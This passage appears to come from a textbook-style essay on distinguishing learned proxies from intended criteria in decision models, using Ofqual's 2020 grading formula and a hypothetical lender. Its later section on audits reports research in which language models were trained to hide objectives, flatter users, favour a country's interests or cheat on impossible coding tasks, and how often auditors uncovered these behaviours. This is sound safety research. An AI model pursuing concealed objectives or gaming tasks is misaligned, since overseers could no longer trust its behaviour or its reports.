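England provides a case in which no one needed to investigate where the school variable came from. When the government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated A-level grades with a formula. For each school and subject, it worked out what share of pupils should get each grade:

P = C + r·(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The term q is the share of this year's pupils predicted to get it, based on national data and their earlier exam results, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils. The term r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the shares from the formula determined how far down the ranking each grade went.

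Suppose 10% of a school's pupils had got the top grade in recent years, the predicted shares were 12% for this year's pupils and 9% for earlier ones, and r was 1. Then 13% of this year's pupils would get the top grade. If no recent pupils had got the top grade, and this year's pupils had similar earlier results to their predecessors, nobody would get it, however good the best pupil was. Very small classes were an exception, because Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for them.

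Ofqual published the A-level results on August 13. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Four days later, Ofqual abandoned the formula and let pupils have their teachers' grades where those were higher.

Officials wrote the formula so that the school's history, C, counts in full. More data would have changed the predictions q and p, but not the role of C. In Wisconsin, by contrast, retraining would eventually have reduced the weight on facts about the school if those facts had stopped predicting graduation.

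Prediction played a part in England too, since Ofqual compared several candidate formulas by how well they reproduced the previous year's grades. But people made that comparison and knowingly chose to use schools' past results as a proxy for what they wanted to measure, the grade each pupil would have earned in the exam. The proxy was therefore not a learned one.

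## What evidence would tell a learned proxy from an intended criterion?

Unlike England's grading formula, a finished model may not show whether a person or training set a variable's weight. Suppose two lenders use the same formula, 0.11·S + 0.45·N. At the first, training on a ten-year label produced both weights. At the second, managers decided that school access should count, fixed N's weight at 0.45, and left training to set the weight on S. Call the first the learned model and the second the written model.

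A formula with a given weight on N scores every applicant the same way whether that weight was learned from outcome data or chosen by someone, so testing the finished formula can't reveal which happened. Such tests are still worth running because they show whether N affects the score and by how much. To find out why it does, an investigator needs to retrain the model under different conditions or read documents about how the weight was set.

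### Changing one input

The counterfactual test changes N and holds S fixed. For an applicant with S = 0.5, changing N from 1 to −1 lowers the score from 0.50 to −0.39, and the lender refuses the loan. The learned model and the written one both give this result, so it doesn't distinguish them. In the experiment where loan agents relied on nationality, this kind of test showed the reliance, but the researchers knew where it came from only because they had built the training data.

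A negative result can also mislead. Changing N from 1 to 0.5 leaves this applicant's score at 0.28, above the threshold of 0.2, so someone who looked only at decisions would see no effect. If the lender has deleted N, the model may get the same information from phone contracts and grocery purchases combined. Changing only one of these would then show half of their joint effect.

### Searching for a component

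*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposes a definition of proxy use that covers such combinations. The definition splits a program into a component, which is an intermediate calculation, and the rest of the program, which takes the component's result as an input. The program has proxy use of a trait if some component is both closely associated with the trait and influential on the output.

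They measure association with normalised mutual information:

d(C, Z) = 1 − [H(C|Z) + H(Z|C)] / H(C, Z)

C is the component's result, Z is the trait, and H is entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. H(C|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about C once Z is known. The measure is 1 if C and Z each determine the other and 0 if they are unrelated. It covers prediction in both directions because a large file of inputs will together predict almost any trait, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model.

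A component's influence is the chance that the decision about a randomly chosen person changes when that person is given a second random person's value of the component and everything else stays the same. In the lender's long-run population, influence is about 0.4 for N and 0.1 for S. An analyst sets a minimum for each measure, and the algorithm lists every component that reaches both.

One of their examples is a retailer that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. To disguise this, it also sends the advertisements to people who aren't pregnant and don't look at advertisements. Receiving the advertisements then has no overall association with pregnancy, but the retailer's program still contains a component that detects pregnancy.

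Finding that component requires access to the program's text. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can have all four properties that any sensible definition of proxy use seems to need. Suppose, for example, that a program receives two coin flips, X and Y, and the trait Z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The program calculates Z, then compares Z with X by the same rule, which gives back Y. It has used the trait, but its output is always Y, which is unrelated to Z, and a program that only copied Y would behave identically.

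They tried the method on a model that predicted income from US census data. They had excluded the dataset's marital status variable from training, but the model contained a strong proxy for it, "relationship status", which was nearly the same variable. After they removed that too and retrained the model, a new proxy appeared that combined age, sex and capital losses. This is more direct evidence of substitution than the deletion studies described earlier, which measured accuracy.

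Datta and colleagues leave it to a person, not the algorithm, to judge whether a proxy is acceptable. In a model that predicted which pupils' grades would suffer, low study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. They thought this use was appropriate because study time is plainly relevant to grades.

#### Linear regression

A score is a number rather than a yes or no, so Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018), adapted both measures. For a model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is any sum

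P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

where each α is between 0 and 1, so a component can include just part of a term. The association is the squared correlation between P and the trait. The influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ), the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

If N has a correlation of 0.8 with family wealth, the component 0.45·N has an association of 0.64 with wealth. Its influence is 0.77, while the influence of 0.11·S is below 0.05. The method also works after the lender deletes N. The phone contract and the groceries each have an association of 0.36 with wealth, but their sum has an association of 0.53, which a test of one input at a time would miss. In a model of violent crime rates in US communities, Yeom and colleagues found a combination of 58 inputs with an association of 0.85 with the communities' racial make-up, compared with 0.73 for the most strongly associated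 single input.

Influence is harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Another component of the crime model had an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions. Other terms in the model cancelled most of that variation, so it's debatable how much the component affected anyone.

Yeom and colleagues also let an analyst exempt one input as legitimate. They approximated a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and exempted gang membership. Every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, so much of the model's proxy use came from that one variable. But somebody first had to decide that gang membership was a legitimate criterion. In the lender's formula, N is still a proxy for wealth if the lender exempts S, but the lender can report almost no proxy use if it exempts N. The calculation can't determine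 which input the lender meant to use as a criterion.

### Comparing people who are equal on the criterion

The lender's intended criterion is ability to repay. If decisions depended only on that, N would make no difference among applicants with equal ability. So if N does make a difference among them, something else is affecting the decision, whether it came from training or from a manager.

This test needs a measure of ability to repay that comes from neither the model nor its label. A full payment history might work, though only people who got loans have one. A similar comparison was possible in the hospital study described earlier because its data included both patients' costs and counts of their chronic conditions.

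A poor measure of ability gives false alarms. Suppose a lender bases every score only on true ability, which has a correlation of 0.5 with N and 0.8 with the investigator's measure, and the measure's errors are unrelated to N. A regression of the scores on the measure and N would give N a weight of 0.21, even though the lender did not use N. The measure leaves out part of ability, and N stands in for the missing part, just as it stood in for family wealth in training.

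Even with a perfect measure of true ability, an ideal forecast would fail the test. If true ability equals 0.6·S + 0.4·N plus luck, the best score anyone could calculate in advance is 0.6·S + 0.4·N. Among applicants who turn out to be equally able to repay, a one-unit advantage in N still goes with a score 0.23 higher, because the forecast can't include luck. It would make more sense to test whether N's effect is larger than an ideal forecast would produce, rather than whether it is zero.

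### Training again with an earlier label

An investigator can retrain the model on the same applicants, using their finances after one year as the label. The learned weight on N then falls from 0.45 to 0.10, as in the earlier comparison of horizons, while the written weight stays at 0.45 because it doesn't depend on the labels.

In real cases, a weight may be part learned proxy and part intended criterion. Suppose the managers had let training choose N's weight but added a bonus of 0.2. The weight would be 0.65 with a ten-year label and 0.30 with a one-year label. If the investigator used applicants' present finances as the label, S would predict it perfectly, training would give N no weight, and only the managers' bonus of 0.2 would remain.

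Refitting the model on a one-year label shows whether N counts for its own sake or because it helps to predict the label, but it doesn't show why anyone chose the ten-year label. The managers may have chosen it because they cared about applicants' long-run welfare and wanted the model to favour whatever promotes it. N's weight would still fall to 0.10 in the refit, even though they intended the ten-year view.

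A weight that is the same at two horizons can also mislead. In the earlier example where neighbourhoods changed quickly, training gave N a weight of 0.10 with both a one-year and a five-year label. A lender that compared only those two might conclude that somebody had set the weight. Comparing several horizons would help, since the weight in that example rose to 0.13 at two years before it fell.

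The investigator also has to keep the applicants, inputs and training settings the same. If the one-year version used more recent applicants, for instance, N's weight could change because of changes in the city rather than the different horizon.

### People who moved

N and family wealth usually go together, so it helps to find people for whom they don't. Suppose a housing lottery placed some past applicants in their neighbourhoods, as Moving to Opportunity partly did with its vouchers. Among people whom chance alone had placed, N would carry no information about family wealth. An investigator could refit the model on them:

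- If N only marks wealth, its learned weight falls to about zero.
- If neighbourhoods really do improve finances, the learned weight stays near 0.45.
- The written weight stays at 0.45 in either case.

So this refit separates a written weight from a learned one only if N is a marker. A sample of 100 lottery movers would be enough, because the learned weight would have a standard error of about 0.09, small enough to tell 0.45 from zero. But it is hard to find people who moved by chance at least ten years ago. People who chose to move are less useful, because a family that moves to a better school district may have just come into money.

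Asking the managers about an imaginary mover can also provide evidence, without a ten-year wait. If a lottery moved an applicant to an area with better schools and their finances stayed the same, should their score rise? The formula raises it by 0.45 for each unit of N. Managers who wanted school access to count would say yes, while those who cared only about ability to repay would probably say no, unless they believed that the schools would make repayment easier. The managers should answer before they see the model's scores, because people are good at finding reasons for a rule once they have seen it.

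The employer closure described earlier is the corresponding test for the steering agent. The agent may keep sending people to the same district just because it has not registered the closure, so the investigator should check that it has, and that it still handles other tasks well.

### Training again on new samples

Sometimes several rules fit the data almost equally well, a problem that machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Training produces only one of them, and small chance differences can determine which.

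With only S and N as inputs, N's learned weight would vary little between random samples of 1,500 applicants, with a standard error of about 0.03. Suppose the lender adds local house prices, which have a correlation of 0.99 with N. The standard error of N's weight rises to about 0.16, so the weight might be 0.3 in one sample and 0.6 in the next. The combined weight on the two inputs still has a standard error of only 0.03, so the data determine how much the neighbourhood counts in total but leave the split between N and house prices uncertain.

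A weight that varies like this is good evidence that nobody set it. But a stable weight isn't evidence that somebody did, since N's learned weight is very stable when house prices aren't in the file.

Two neural networks can also learn different rules from identical data if their training starts from different random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Retraining with several seeds would reveal this variation, but not preferences that come from the network's design, such as the preference for shape over colour in Brown and Young's maze agents.

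#### Attribution scores

When inputs overlap, attribution scores can also credit an input that the model ignores. These scores divide a model's output among its inputs and are a common way to explain a decision. Suppose a model gives N a weight of 0.45 and ignores house prices. One method reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, estimates the missing ones from those already revealed, and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. For an applicant with both N and house prices at 1, each would get about half the credit, because the method uses house prices to estimate N when N is missing.

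Another method changes one input at a time and correctly attributes none of the prediction to house prices. But it has to test the model on combinations that almost never occur among applicants, such as the best schools with the cheapest houses, where a complex model may behave strangely. Wisconsin's feature comparison had a related problem, because the share of the prediction attributed to schools depended on adding the school data first.

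A lender that told a rejected applicant "house prices lowered your score" might be describing a real pattern in the data but misstating how the model calculated the score.

### Reading the records

Documents are the only direct evidence of what people meant. The useful ones are the specification, the list of inputs with the reason for each, the training code and dated review notes.

A weight that someone wrote into the model should appear in a policy and a line of code, while a learned weight shouldn't appear in any document from before training. Retraining the learned model with its original code and data should produce the 0.45 weight again. Code is better evidence than a policy paper because an investigator can experiment with it. If one line looks like a bonus for N, the investigator can delete it, retrain the model, and see how much of the weight disappears.

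The date of a document strongly affects what it can show. A memo written before training that explains why school access should count is evidence of intention, but the same memo written a year later might be an excuse. A review note from year 3 that mentions N's weight shows that the lender was tolerating it from then on at the latest.

A missing document is weak evidence if the lender keeps few documents. A model trained to copy earlier decisions can also inherit weights from an older model, as may have happened at Earnest, and those weights won't appear in the new model's code. An investigator who read only the new model's records would call such a variable a learned proxy, which is true of that model but omits that a person originally chose the weight.

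### Audits for hidden objectives

A large neural network might have a hidden objective, which a formula with two weights could not. Researchers have been testing whether auditors could find one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret objective, and other teams investigate the model without knowing the objective.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their language model exploited biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and concealed this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Human teams can play a game only once, so later work has mostly used AI investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of these solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it pooled findings from many parallel investigations.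 Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key to winning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes a network's internal activity in ordinary English. Investigators that had the tool found the root cause of the same model's behaviour more often than those with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so an auditor has to confirm them by other means.

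#### How often audits succeed

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many texts for the first one to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the rate. One that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%, partly because it also produced false confessions.

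Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on the type of training that had produced the model's behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) similarly found that, across 61 smaller models, hidden behaviours were often harder to read from a model's internals when the training was more realistic. This suggests that a proxy produced by ordinary training may be hard to find.

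Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An investigator with the add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, about the same as the best tool in the benchmark's own tests. On a copy of the model from the original auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 biased behaviours. But the model's descriptions never mentioned the objective behind all these behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. An auditor of the steering agent could similarly find a list of odd recommendations without learning what connects them.

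Two other tools found planted objectives by comparison. *Diff Mining* (2026) looked at differences in word probabilities, and words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" pointed to biases that researchers had trained into an auditing-game model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compared a model's internal features on prompts that did and didn't bring out a planted objective. Suppressing the features that differed removed the behaviour completely. This is strong causal evidence, but the researchers already knew which prompts would bring the objective out.

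#### The closest case to the lender

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, for example whether to buy a car given details such as its colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one analysis tool, and had to predict the rest.

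The auditors' accuracy was mostly above 90% when the rule used one field, but when it used four, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. The most successful tools, which traced how strongly each field affected the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on average and were much better at identifying which fields mattered. Most other tools' output depended on which field was being examined, whether or not the rule used it.

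Some of the models could also explain their decisions, and Zhong and colleagues controlled whether the explanations were true.

| What the auditor had | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 73.1% |

A true explanation was more useful than any of the analysis tools, and a false one was slightly worse than having no explanation. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether an explanation is true.

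Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found the same dependence on explanations in a medical setting. They trained language models to take shortcuts based on a patient's race, gender or age, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated the 163 models that had learned their shortcut well enough. It identified the race shortcut most successfully and the age shortcut least. When it could only question the models, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A neighbourhood proxy that a model never mentions would presumably be harder to find.

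The audit's set-up can also change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one case, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the AI auditor was given transcripts of the agent's behaviour on a related benchmark. Giving auditors only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase, so the auditor had mainly learned what to look for. In another case, giving the auditor a real codebase cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Someone who ran only one of these audits could have judged the same agent either safe or badly behaved, depending on the set-up.

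Researchers planted almost every objective in these studies, so the success rates apply to objectives that somebody chose. Nobody knows the rate for proxies that models learned without anyone planting them, because no one has a list of those to check against. Even a successful audit would show that the steering agent favours school access, but not whether anyone at the lender intended that.

### When several objectives fit the same behaviour

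Working out an agent's reward from its choices runs into what researchers call the identifiability problem: many rewards would produce exactly the same choices. One version of it is harmless. Suppose the steering agent earns reward for an applicant's finances, and somebody adds a payment at every step equal to

γ·Φ(next home) − Φ(present home)

where Φ is the school access at a home and γ, as before, sets how much later rewards count. Each move to a better district earns a payment, so this looks like a reward for school access. But when the payments are discounted and added up over time, each Φ cancels with the one before it, and only −Φ(first home) remains. That total is the same whatever the agent does. An agent with these payments and one without them would therefore have the same best choices in any housing market. No test of behaviour could separate them, and no applicant would have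 a reason to care.

Ambiguity between rewards is dangerous when they agree only in the recorded situations, as the right and wrong weights did for the flight-booking assistant. A test where the steering agent's possible goals, such as school access and high house prices, favor different choices can rule some of them out, but it can't rule out alternatives that nobody thought to test.

To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, an investigator also has to assume that the agent is competent. An agent that skilfully gets people into good school districts makes the same choices as one that tries to keep them out and always fails. The second explanation is implausible, but behaviour alone can't rule it out. Design records provide a different kind of evidence. A line of code that rewards the agent for school access would establish what its reward was, but not what it had learned to pursue.

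### Which test to run first

The table applies the tests to the two lenders with the same formula.

| Test | Learned model | Written model | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change N from 1 to −1 | Score falls from 0.50 to −0.39 | Same | No |
| Measure 0.45·N against family wealth | Association 0.64, influence 0.77 | Same | No |
| Compare people equally able to repay | N still affects the score | Same | No |
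| Retrain on a one-year label | Weight on N falls to 0.10 | Stays at 0.45 | Yes, if neighbourhoods change slowly |
| Retrain on lottery movers | Falls to about 0 if N marks wealth, stays near 0.45 if it is a cause | Stays at 0.45 | Only if N is a marker |
| Retrain on new samples | Stable, unless the file contains a near-copy of N | Stays at 0.45 | Only if there is a near-copy |
| Read the records | No earlier document sets the weight | A policy and a line of code do | Yes, if the records are complete |
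| Audit for a hidden objective | Two visible weights, so nothing to find | Same | No |

It makes sense to copy the records first, because this takes little effort and documents written after an investigation starts are weaker evidence. The counterfactual test and the component search come next, because they need only the finished model and some applicant data. If neither N nor any combination that stands in for it has much influence, there is no proxy to explain and the investigation can stop.

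If N does matter, the one-year refit gives the most information for the effort. The lender already has the data, and the two explanations predict very different weights. Retraining on new samples takes little extra work and shows how far to trust the refit. The investigator can then use the result to decide what to look for in the records. If N's weight stayed at 0.45, the investigator should look for the line that fixed it at that value. If it fell to 0.10, the review notes matter more, because they may show whether anyone had noticed the weight and kept it.

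A lender can postpone the comparison of equally able applicants until it has a good independent measure of ability to repay. For most lenders, the refit on lottery movers comes last, since few will have enough suitable people whose ten-year period has ended. An audit for hidden objectives is worth doing only for something like the steering agent, where it should start early because its findings help identify which situations to test.
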